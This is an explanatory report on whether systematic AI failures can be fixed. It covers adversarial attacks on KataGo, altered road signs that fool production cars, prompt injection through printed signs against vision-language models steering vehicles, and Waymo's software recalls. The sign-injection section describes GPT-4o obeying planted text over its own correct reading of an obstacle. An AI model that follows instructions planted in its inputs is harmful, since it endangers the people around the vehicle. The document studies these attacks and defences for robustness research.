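Another attacker that Wang and colleagues trained against the patched program found a different weakness. It lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones with a ring, then encloses the ring from outside and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. A human amateur could easily save the ring by capturing the group inside it first.

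The ring attacker plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it, but it won 97.3% of games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which takes KataGo over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

Other programs had the same weakness. With no further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. A person who understood the pattern could use it against other programs more successfully than the attacker that had discovered it. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, and also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each. Other players used the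 ring to beat several more programs.

### Training on examples

In December 2022, Wu began adding ring positions to KataGo's training. At first, 0.08% of its practice games started from positions Wu had set up by hand. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as players found other kinds of ring. By May 2023, KataGo needed just 32 visits to win all 50 test games against the original attacker. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the patched program, and the attacker won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The attacker still used a ring, but in the middle of one side of the board instead of the corner.

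*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) reports attacks on two later versions of KataGo. Against the version from December 2023, a retrained ring attacker won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. Another attacker exploited a new weakness, called the "gift". KataGo lets the attacker capture two stones for no good reason and then needs to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids this, so a group of the attacker's stones that should have died survives. The gift attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits, but its win rate fell sharply above about 1,000 visits.

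Wu added positions from both attacks to the training in February 2024. By May, the ring attacker's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift attacker's from 91% to zero at 512. But Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring attacker, which made larger, more oblong rings and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits. In their introduction, they report that retraining an attacker raised its win rate against this defence from 0% to 92%, using 8% as much computing as the defence, but they don't give the number of visits for the 92%.

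### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Perhaps KataGo's training had included too few kinds of ring. To test this, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker until it stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the new version of KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself.

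The final version of KataGo lost only a few percent of games to the attackers it had trained against. But when the researchers trained the attacker once more, it won 59% of games at 4,096 visits. They also trained a new attacker, starting from a version of the original saved before it had learned to use rings. The new attacker had no access to the intermediate versions of KataGo, but it also learned a ring attack. With less than 5% as much computing as the program it was attacking, it won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096.

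The table shows how a ring attacker trained against each version did as KataGo searched more. The attackers always used 600 visits.

| Version of KataGo | Attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits | Attacker's win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, unpatched | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits |
| May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |
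| After the nine rounds | 59% | 42% at 65,536 visits |

The rows don't show whether KataGo was becoming more or less secure over time, because the attackers had different amounts of training. The attacker in the May 2024 row was still improving when the researchers stopped training it to save money on computing. It also won 35% of games against the December 2023 version at 65,536 visits, which is more than the attacker in the December 2023 row won.

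The figures of 5% and 8% make it look as if attacking took less computing than it did, because they compare the attacker with all the computing that went into the program, most of which was used for learning to play Go. The nine rounds took about 4,400 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics chip) up to the final version of KataGo, and the new attacker took about 1,400, or roughly a third as much. Within the nine rounds, teaching KataGo to resist known attacks took only 282 GPU-days in total, while training the attackers took 5,114. A defender who wants to patch more gaps therefore mainly needs a way to find them with less computing.

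This defence also made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the unpatched version won 66% of games against the final one.

### A different kind of network

All the programs known to have the weakness probably used convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board. A ring can stretch across much of the board, so such a network might have trouble recognising it as a whole. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program won two of three games against professionals at 65,536 visits.

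The original ring attacker won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits without retraining. After retraining, it won 78% at 65,536 visits, and Pelrine also beat the transformer at that setting. Training the attacker, including its original version, took more than four times as much computing as training the transformer. But the attack showed that the weakness was not limited to convolutional networks.

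The researchers also built a position on a small 11 × 11 board in which Black was winning. At 512 visits, the transformer gave White an 80% chance of winning. When they changed one stone to break the ring, it correctly gave White less than 2%.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that alternates between convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 of Wang and colleagues' recorded games, the estimated chance of a successful attack was 24%, compared with 70% for a purely convolutional network. However, Ju and Wu's team didn't retrain an attacker against the new network. KataGo's patches had also worked well against old attacks, so the result doesn't show that the mixed design would withstand a new one.

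### Why one pattern can be many gaps

Explaining the weakness in a 2023 comment on the forum post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than one game in 1,000. Judging them correctly would probably require a more complicated method that uses more of the network's capacity. Because the rings are so rare, a network that learns from its own games gains almost nothing from such a method. Small rings, such as the stones around a single empty point, appear constantly, and KataGo handles them well.

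Large rings also vary hugely. Wu, commenting on Tseng and colleagues' results, listed some of the ways rings differ, including the size of the ring, the safety of the group inside it and the number of liberties each group has. Ten such features with only two options each would give 1,024 kinds of fight. Ordinary fights in Go are just as varied, but KataGo plays enough of them in practice games to learn them reasonably well, and too little of that skill carries over to rings.

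In Wu's account, an attacker happens to find one or two of the many gaps and keeps exploiting them, since it can win without finding others. Training the Go program on the attacker's games closes those gaps but leaves most of the others open to the next attacker.

The nine rounds support this explanation. Successive attackers changed the size and position of the ring and the shape of the group inside it. Tseng and colleagues judged that a human who had learned to beat one of these attacks could beat them all, but each change was enough to beat a program that had learned to resist the previous attacks. The last attacker from the nine rounds also won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 version of KataGo, which Wu had patched separately, so the two independent efforts had left some of the same weaknesses.

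Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on two positions that differed by one stone, which completed a ring in one of them. The activity differed strongly in a few places, and Wu's training on ring positions had changed the network in those same places. The patch seems to have changed the relevant part of the network without teaching it a general method. In the 2025 version of their paper, Tseng and colleagues concluded that the best Go programs still fail to represent ring shapes, which amateurs easily learn to recognize.

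The gift has a different cause, according to Wu. The rule against repeated positions almost never affects which move is best, and the shape involved is usually harmless. When Wu changed the rule, the network's predictions for these positions stayed the same, which suggests that it had learned to ignore the rule there. The damage follows within two or three moves, so a modest amount of search usually finds it. With a ring, the decisive mistake can come many moves before the capture, so even far more search may miss it.

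The ring weakness behaved more like many small flaws when it was patched, although it had looked like the single large flaw that favours the defender in Anderson's models. Attackers who knew the pattern still knew where to look for the remaining gaps.

### Did attacks become more expensive?

The patches made some attacks harder. Wang and colleagues found that raising the win rate took more computing against the May 2023 version than against the unpatched one. After the nine rounds, the new attacker learned to beat KataGo at low visits sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the unpatched version. But it stalled at 4,096 visits, where the original had won almost every game. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to copy the ring attack against the December 2023 version at 512 visits.

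Attacks didn't become steadily harder, however. Pelrine copied the later attack with larger rings on the third attempt, against the same version of KataGo at 4,096 visits. Training the program that plays this attack took only 293 GPU-days beyond those already used for an earlier one, compared with 1,098 for the previous ring attacker and 2,223 for the original. An attacker who can start from an old attack may therefore need much less compute than the first one did.

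An attacker that stops improving during training is also weak evidence that a program is secure. The original ring attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked even at high visit counts. Tseng and colleagues couldn't predict which of their training runs would improve in a similarly sudden way.

### How far the lesson reaches

Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it should be an easy place to make AI robust. The programs play far better than people, the rules limit what an attacker can do, and the researchers knew which weakness they wanted to remove. Adam Gleave, who worked on both studies, concluded in Scientific American that if the problem can't be solved in Go, there is little prospect of soon patching similar problems such as jailbreaks in ChatGPT.

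But Go also gave the attackers advantages they might not have elsewhere. They could play as many games as their resources allowed against a fixed copy of KataGo, with no penalty for losing. A company can penalize failed attempts and update its system during an attack. Wu also devoted less than 1% of KataGo's practice games to the problem, because he wanted to preserve its ordinary strength. Language models learn first from human writing, not from games against themselves, so their weaknesses may have other causes, though attackers have adapted to many of their defences too.

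The researchers also did not try every kind of defence. Playing only against itself may have kept KataGo from exploring unusual positions. Tseng and colleagues suggest training Go programs against a varied population of opponents, which might discover weaknesses like the ring without a person pointing them out.

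## Can altered road signs fool the cars people buy?

Researchers have fooled several production cars with altered road signs, but most published attacks fail on most cars. The Go researchers could train their attackers against an exact copy of KataGo, but car makers keep their sign-recognition software secret. Researchers therefore usually develop an attack on an openly available model and hope it also works on cars. Many cars also store the signs they have recognized, which makes it harder to hide a real sign and easier to pass off a false one.

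### From the laboratory to the test track

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues altered a real stop sign so that an image classifier misclassified it as a different sign. The attack worked on all the images they took in controlled settings and on 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. But they had built the classifier themselves and knew exactly how it worked. The classifier also received pictures already cropped to the sign, while a car first has to find the sign in a street scene.

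Two years later, Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) described three attacks on Tesla's driver-assistance system, none of which involved road signs. An image in front of the windscreen switched on the wipers, and altered road markings led the car towards the wrong lane. The third attack used flaws in ordinary software to steer the car with a game controller.

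Tesla replied that it had fixed the main software flaw with updates in 2017 and 2018, before the lab reported it. In its replies about the other two attacks, which relied on errors of perception, Tesla mentioned no repair. It said that drivers would never face the wiper test in real life, and that they could override the steering at any time and should be ready to do so.

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, tested a production car on a closed track in Israel. About 40% of their altered speed-limit signs fooled it, and those signs worked on almost every lap. The car either read the wrong limit or stopped recognizing signs for about a minute. The researchers had screened about 1,500 candidates in the laboratory and printed only some of the most promising, so a typical candidate would probably have been much less likely to fool the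 car. They didn't name the car, so its maker didn't have to respond publicly.

In 2020, the security company McAfee showed that a misread sign could also change how a car drives. Its researchers tested two 2016 Tesla models with camera systems made by Mobileye. A small alteration made the system read a 35 mph limit as 85 mph, and the cruise control accelerated the car until the tester braked. The researchers had first used an elaborate alteration designed to fool their own classifier, then found that a much simpler one fooled the car. The acceleration seemed to occur only if the driver switched on the cruise control in a particular way.

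McAfee had told Tesla and Mobileye about the problem in the autumn of 2019. Both thanked the researchers but announced no plans to fix it in existing cars. Mobileye said that its newer cameras could handle such signs, and the alteration didn't fool a 2020 car in McAfee's very limited tests. Tesla had already stopped using Mobileye's cameras, and its newest cars at the time didn't seem to read signs at all. So the fix came with new hardware, and the older cars still had the flaw.

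Beene (2020) reported in Bloomberg that Mobileye also argued that the altered sign could fool human drivers and that its system was designed to assist a driver, not replace one. The company said that autonomous cars would check what their cameras saw against maps and other data. Those checks would help against a false speed limit on a mapped road, but less when a sign is new or temporary.

### Thirty tests on four cars

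Each of these demonstrations involved one maker's system, so none could show how common the weakness was. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four 2023 and 2024 car models, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. To protect the makers, the researchers listed five possible models, including the Tesla Model 3 and the Toyota Camry, without saying which four they had tested.

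The researchers concentrated on hiding attacks, which alter a real sign so that the car fails to recognize it. One car could recognize only stop signs, two only speed-limit signs, and one both, which gave the researchers five functions to attack. They used three published methods, from Eykholt's team in 2018, Zhao and colleagues in 2019, and Jia and colleagues in 2022. They developed each attack on two openly available models, which made 30 combinations of function, method and model, and drove past each altered sign three times. The cars recognized the unaltered signs every time.

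| Method | Success rate on other models, according to the original paper | Combinations that worked on the four cars |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt's team, 2018 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2019 | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| Jia and colleagues, 2022 | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The gap between 51.6% and 6.67% exists partly because the researchers measured success differently. Earlier studies generally measured the share of video frames in which an attack worked. Wang, Xie and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the car failed to show the sign when the driver needed it.

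The two combinations that worked both made the same car miss stop signs, in all three runs. That car still recognized every altered speed-limit sign. The method with the best published results had fooled a commercial car in its original study, but it failed against all four cars tested here. Laboratory results therefore did not reliably predict which car an attack would fool.

Three runs per combination are too few to rule out attacks that work only occasionally. An attack that succeeds a third of the time would fail all three runs about 30% of the time. But it's very unlikely that many of the 28 failed combinations were that effective, since they failed in all 84 runs.

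The researchers estimated that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous because it counts every car from the five listed brands, including one brand they didn't test, and assumes that all of a brand's models behave alike.

### How cars remember signs

While investigating why so many attacks failed, Wang, Xie and colleagues found that some of the cars kept a sign in memory after it was gone. They showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, took it away, waited for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot where it had been. In every trial, three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking keeps an object in memory for at most about three seconds after it disappears, but these cars remembered the sign until they had passed its location.

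To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could recognize it. If the car recognizes the sign even once, it remembers it. A false sign has to work only once, for the same reason. Suppose there are m such moments, and an attack succeeds at moment j with probability pⱼ, independently of the others. The chance of hiding a real sign is then

p₁p₂…pₘ,

and the chance of making the car accept a false one is, as with any repeated tries,

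1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₘ).

The table applies these formulas to five moments with equal chances.

| Chance of success at each moment | Chance of hiding a real sign | Chance that the car accepts a false sign |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 67% |
| 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 80% | 33% | 99.97% |

An attack with an 80% chance of working at any given moment would hide a sign on only a third of drives, but it would almost always create a false one. Even an attack with a 20% chance would create a false sign on two-thirds of drives.

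Treating the five moments as independent exaggerates the difference. The car sees the same sign in the same light throughout its approach, so an attack that works at one moment will probably work at the next. If it always worked at all five moments or at none, both chances would be 80%. Real cases probably lie between these extremes. In the tests on the four cars, every combination of car and sign either worked on all three runs or failed on all three, which suggests that the car and sign mattered far more than chance.

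Wang, Xie and colleagues used these formulas to re-estimate how well the published methods would work on a car with a memory. On the model it was developed for, the 2018 method hid a stop sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but its estimated chance of hiding the sign for a whole approach was only 6.6%. The 2019 method, when transferred to six other research models, had an estimated 12.4% chance of hiding a stop sign and a 64.2% chance of creating a false one.

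The number of moments depends on the car's speed. If a car can recognize a sign from a distance d, travels at speed v and needs a time t to store the sign, then

m = d/(vt).

For safety, the researchers tested the cars at only 5 mph, on the roof of a parking garage. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at that speed, but less than four seconds at 30 mph. The cars therefore had about six times as many chances to recognize each sign as they would have at 30 mph, so some of the attacks that failed might work better in normal traffic.

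Memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed, because the one car without it also resisted every attack, and the car that missed stop signs had it. Weak transfer from the research models probably explains much of the rest. The researchers call memory only a potential major factor. They think maps are an unlikely explanation, since no map would have included signs put up temporarily on a garage roof.

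### A defence that helps one kind of attack

The memory probably wasn't designed for security. The car has to store a new speed limit until it reaches the sign, where the limit takes effect, and a stop sign remains relevant until the car has passed it. The memory happens to protect drivers against hidden signs, but it makes attacks with false signs easier. A defence against hidden signs therefore needs to work at only one moment during the approach, while a defence against false signs has to work throughout.

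According to Ars Technica's *Signs from above*, an Israeli university team had earlier projected an image of a sign so briefly that many people would have missed it, yet a driver-assistance system accepted it. Mobileye said this didn't count as spoofing. A company that doesn't regard an error as a flaw has little reason to patch it, however repeatable the error is.

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested false signs on two production cars from leading brands. The images were meant to look like street art or advertising to people but like a traffic sign to a car. The cars recognized a false sign in 97% of runs. One displayed a speed limit of 5 km/h and the other a warning about children crossing. In a survey of 121 people, 21% saw a real sign in such images, compared with 90% for genuine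 signs.

The contrast with the hiding attacks fits the prediction that faking a sign is easier than hiding one. It doesn't prove that memory is the cause, because the attack method was also new. The success rate counts what appeared on the car's display, and the study didn't show either car braking or slowing down. The researchers report unnecessary emergency stops in ten out of ten trials, but those trials took place in a driving simulator. Like Wang, Xie and colleagues, they didn't name the car brands.

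Ma and colleagues also tested three tools that search camera images for suspicious patches. The tool that stopped the most attacks still let 44% through, and it reduced the recognition of genuine signs to 4%. Another preserved 97% of the recognition of genuine signs but let 83% of attacks through. A car maker would probably reject both, the first because it makes sign recognition almost useless and the second because it stops so few attacks.

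### One weak model, many cars

Because attacks transfer poorly between models, someone who puts up an altered sign beside a busy road can't expect it to affect most of the cars that pass. But an attack that works on one car should work on every other car with the same camera and software, and an attacker can practise quickly on a rented one. Wang, Xie and colleagues needed a little over two hours per car for their tests.

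The researchers told all four companies about their results. A failure this repeatable should be easy to study, but the name of the company whose car missed stop signs is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it has fixed the flaw. McAfee's experience with the older Teslas suggests that a maker may fix its next generation of cars and leave millions of others unchanged. At the time, more than 40 million vehicles used Mobileye's cameras, though McAfee had shown the flaw in only one version of the camera.

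### Signs that give orders

Some experimental vehicles decide what to do using a vision-language model, which processes images and text together. Such a model can interpret unusual situations that a sign classifier has no category for, but it may also follow written instructions that have nothing to do with traffic rules. An attacker could then put a command on a sign in plain words that people can also read, without disguising it.

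Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CHAI* with two models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the openly available InternVL2.5. They designed misleading signs using one set of images and tested them on new ones. They also printed signs for a small robot car whose path was blocked, so the correct decision was to stop. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted, with both results where the researchers tried two positions for the sign.

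| Test | GPT-4o without the sign | GPT-4o with the sign | InternVL2.5 without the sign | InternVL2.5 with the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New driving images | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Small robot car | 4% | 88% and 93% | 17% | 54% and 42% |

Without a sign, InternVL2.5 already gave the attacker's answer on a third of the driving images, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points. In a separate drone simulation, the aircraft always chose the safe roof without a sign, but a sign diverted it to an unsafe roof in 92% of runs.

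GPT-4o's explanations show why this differs from the attacks on ordinary classifiers. In one test with the robot car, GPT-4o recognized the obstacle and noted that driving on could cause a collision, but then took the sign as evidence that driving on was safe. It had interpreted the scene correctly but gave the text too much weight. Burbano and colleagues think the attacks carried over to new images better on GPT-4o because it was better at reading. If so, making models better at reading text in images would make the problem worse.

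Making the model ignore all text would not be a good patch either, because real road signs contain text. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), a driving model followed a direction on a billboard in one edited street photo and ignored a genuine road-closed sign in another. The paper's defence, which is meant to detect whether text is relevant to the task, handled both examples correctly. Two edited photos can't show how often it would be right on a real street.

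Another study, *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), moved from simulation to physical tests of navigation, including one outdoors at road level. Burbano and colleagues did not test a production car or a model trained specifically for driving, and they note that such training wouldn't necessarily remove the weakness. Their results are a warning to designers who plan to let general-purpose models steer vehicles, but provide little evidence about the cars now on sale.

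### Misuse on public roads

According to Security Affairs, researchers in another study of projected images wrote in 2020 that nobody had yet seen such attacks outside research. They thought the risk of being identified had deterred attackers, who usually had to go to the scene. There still appears to be no documented case of someone maliciously altering a sign to fool a car on a public road. McAfee's head of threat research told Beene that attackers were unlikely to bother until cars became truly autonomous, because a human driver could still correct the car's mistake.

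Fully driverless cars are now common enough to attract abuse, and the best-documented case did not require an adversarial example. A man in Denver has been trapping Waymo's driverless taxis with ordinary traffic cones and throwing eggs at them. *Un mystérieux conducteur de Lyft harcèle les robotaxis Waymo* (San Vicente, 2026) reports at least 30 such incidents since the service began there in September, all attributed to him.

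The cars recognize the cones correctly and treat the area as closed, as their designers intended. The man exploits this predictable behaviour, which Waymo can't simply remove because a car that ignored cones would endanger road workers. Human staff might help, as might cars that judge context better.

The risk of being identified hasn't deterred him either, and for now each attempt costs him little more than the price of the eggs. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that his car is registered to a company that supplies Lyft drivers. Prosecutors have not charged him, saying there was no damage and therefore no crime, but they are collecting evidence and looking for a legal way to stop him. Waymo put its total losses at about $2,000 and said it would support whatever action the police considered appropriate.

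## Did software recalls cure the repeated errors of driverless cars?

The best-documented software recall of driverless cars did not stop the error it targeted, at least at first. Robotaxis run by Alphabet's Waymo kept passing stopped school buses for months after an update that the company had described as the remedy. An earlier recall, over collisions with gates and chains, seems to have worked better. There is too little public evidence to judge most other recalls.

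Driverless fleets are a good test of whether systematic failures are easy to fix. Every car runs the same software, so an error in one car will probably recur in others that meet the same situation. The company can update all its cars within days, without waiting for users to install a patch. The cars also drive so much that even rare errors turn up. In October 2025, Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week. When the US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened its inquiry, it knew of only one Waymo car that had passed a stopped school bus. It reasoned in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that, with so much driving, there had probably been others.

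### What a software recall is

In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to NHTSA and provide a remedy. For a driverless fleet, the company sends out new software, often before it files the recall. The filing is then mainly a public record of the defect, the vehicles affected and the remedy.

If failures continue after a recall, NHTSA can open a recall query to investigate whether the remedy was adequate or covered enough vehicles. A query can lead to a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the remedy failed. Ordinary software can also prompt a query, so an incomplete fix is not always a sign that machine learning is to blame. In October 2026, for example, NHTSA opened one after five owners of Ford Maverick pickups complained that the rear-view camera still froze after an update.

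### Waymo and the school buses

Drivers in Texas and other states must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, a sign that swings out from its side. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around its front, near children who were getting off, and down the other side. NHTSA opened its first inquiry on 17 October.

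Waymo explained the error in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, which did not cause the error until a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on to clear the road.

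This failure should have been easy to fix. Waymo's engineers noticed that incidents were becoming more frequent, found the cause in October and changed the software so that the cars gave priority to waiting for the bus. They began installing the update on 5 November and finished on 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case. On 10 December, Waymo filed recall 25E084, which covered 3,067 cars.

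But the incidents continued. In a letter of 20 November, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem* reports that five came after Waymo told the district on 5 November that updates were in place. Some cars didn't receive the fix until 17 November, so those five are weaker evidence against it than later incidents. On 1 December, a Waymo car passed a bus that had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to a statement quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January. Another followed on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating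 another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, because most of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025. The query will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Reuters, in Claims Journal, 2026) reports that it covers 2,895 vehicles.

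Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny, which quotes the reply in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), could not check the claim and reports that NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential.

### One error with several causes

At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, described it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on a busy street in Austin. The car then sent a query to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars, to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. The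 assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, but there was no crash.

The remote assistant was supposed to be a safeguard, but here the assistant's wrong answer set the car moving again. Changing how the software ranks its priorities would not have prevented that. A parent at the kerb would see both failures as the same, just as a dermatologist would see one failure in a classifier that misses melanoma for several reasons. The problem also occurs outside AI. In November 2026, NHTSA began a new analysis of Honda and Acura engines that fail to restart after stopping automatically, partly because the failures resembled those in an earlier investigation but seemed to have different causes and responded differently to repairs.

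The violations may have had several causes even before the update. In its report to NHTSA, Waymo linked 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November to the defect. The Austin district alone had counted 19 violations by 20 November. Some of these may not have led to citations, and others may have had causes that the update didn't address.

The NTSB is still investigating. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. Investigators have not yet published enough to show how many of the later incidents involved remote assistants, how many came from the original defect and how many had some other cause.

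The Austin district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. This fixed rule would have prevented these incidents whatever their cause, much as one rule stopped KataGo from passing too early. On 24 November, NHTSA's head of defect investigations emailed Waymo to ask whether it had complied or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused, believing its recent updates were enough to improve safety (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*). Such a rule is reliable because it gives up a whole part of the service, and a company that thinks it has found the cause has little reason to accept that.

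### Did the update help?

The update may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks, while nearly a year passed between the end of the update and the recall query. If there were, for example, 10 incidents in those nine weeks and 12 in the roughly 35 school weeks that followed, the weekly rate would have fallen by almost 70%.

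A proper comparison would also count how often the cars met stopped school buses. If there were b incidents in B encounters before the update and a incidents in A encounters after it, the share of failures that disappeared would be

1 − (a/A)/(b/B).

In a December 2025 letter to Waymo, *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, NHTSA asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Without that number, outsiders can only make rough estimates from calendar dates.

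In Austin, the district counted an average of 1.5 violations a week up to 20 November, then five in the next eight weeks. If holidays took up three of those weeks, the old rate would have produced seven or eight. Even if the rate hadn't changed, five or fewer would occur by chance about a quarter of the time, so these figures don't show a clear improvement.

The absence of citations since March is better evidence. It covers about 20 school weeks, in which the old rate would have produced about 30 violations in Austin alone. If no violations occurred in that time, the true rate is probably below 0.15 a week, a tenth of the old rate. However, a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and issues the citation. The bus in the January incident had cameras to record violations, but buses elsewhere may not.

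If Waymo's claim is complete, the error has probably become much rarer. But violations continued until late March, so changes that Waymo made after November may have helped more than the update it named as the remedy.

### Other recalls

The table compares four other recalls.

| Recall | Error | Fix | Evidence that it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, December 2023 | Drivers stopped paying attention while the Autopilot system steered | More warnings and stricter checks on drivers | Weak: crashes continued, and NHTSA opened a recall query |
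| Waymo, February 2024 | Two cars hit the same towed truck | Better prediction of how towed vehicles move | Very little, because the situation is so rare |
| Waymo, May 2025 | Cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers | Better detection and avoidance of barriers | Fairly good: NHTSA closed its inquiry |
| Waymo, June 2026 | Cars entered closed construction zones on freeways | Better recognition, new priorities and lower speeds | Too early to tell |

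An error can recur within minutes in a fleet of driverless cars. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup a few minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup, which faced backwards and stuck out at an angle, and both cars misjudged where it would go. Waymo updated its cars within weeks, but few of them will ever encounter a truck towed like that, so years without another such collision would be weak evidence that the fix worked.

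Waymo's recall over collisions with gates and chains is the best candidate for a fix that lasted. Waymo reported 16 of these collisions between 2022 and the end of 2024, and Santa Monica Daily Press' *Waymo recalls 1200 self driving cars following minor collisions* reports that the company updated its fleet in late 2024. The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) reports that NHTSA closed a wider inquiry into Waymo's driving in July 2025, citing its analysis of the available data and two recalls, this one and a 2024 recall over a collision with a utility pole. *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators* notes that the agency had found 367 reports, 109 of them about crashes.

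At the earlier rate, a fleet of the same size would have had about three more collisions with barriers in the seven months before NHTSA closed the inquiry. The closure suggests the agency saw no continuing problem, but doesn't prove that the collisions stopped. This error may also have been easier to fix than the one with school buses. A car should almost never drive into a closed gate, whereas its correct response to a school bus depends on the bus's signals, which can change at any moment.

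In the construction-zone case, Waymo's first countermeasures did not prevent a similar error a month later. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times in April 2026. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures including better awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again until it had found and dealt with the causes. It updated the software between 16 and 29 June and began resuming freeway trips on 25 June.

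Waymo said the cars may have failed to recognize the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The second cause resembles the school-bus defect, in which the cars gave too much priority to keeping out of the way. Correcting one such conflict doesn't necessarily correct the next, because the software weighs many goals against each other and new situations bring new combinations. In May 2026, Waymo also reported that its cars might slow but not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

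Tesla's recall was for a different kind of failure, because its Autopilot system needs a driver who watches the road. NHTSA had concluded that the system didn't do enough to keep drivers attentive, and Tesla responded with an update for about two million cars. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a recall query after crashes involving cars that already had the update. It was also concerned that owners had to switch on part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it. Waymo can be sure that every car keeps its update, but Tesla relied partly on inattentive drivers to turn the remedy on and leave it on.

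### Protests with traffic cones

People have also deliberately exploited the predictable behaviour of robotaxis, though none of these recalls concerned such abuse. In San Francisco in 2023, activists from Safe Street Rebel put traffic cones on the bonnets of cars run by Waymo and its then rival Cruise. The cars stopped and stayed put until somebody removed the cone. The group wanted to draw attention to what it saw as the dangers of robotaxis. SlashGear's *Are Waymo Robotaxis Putting School Children At Risk?* mentions its tactics against parked Waymo cars.

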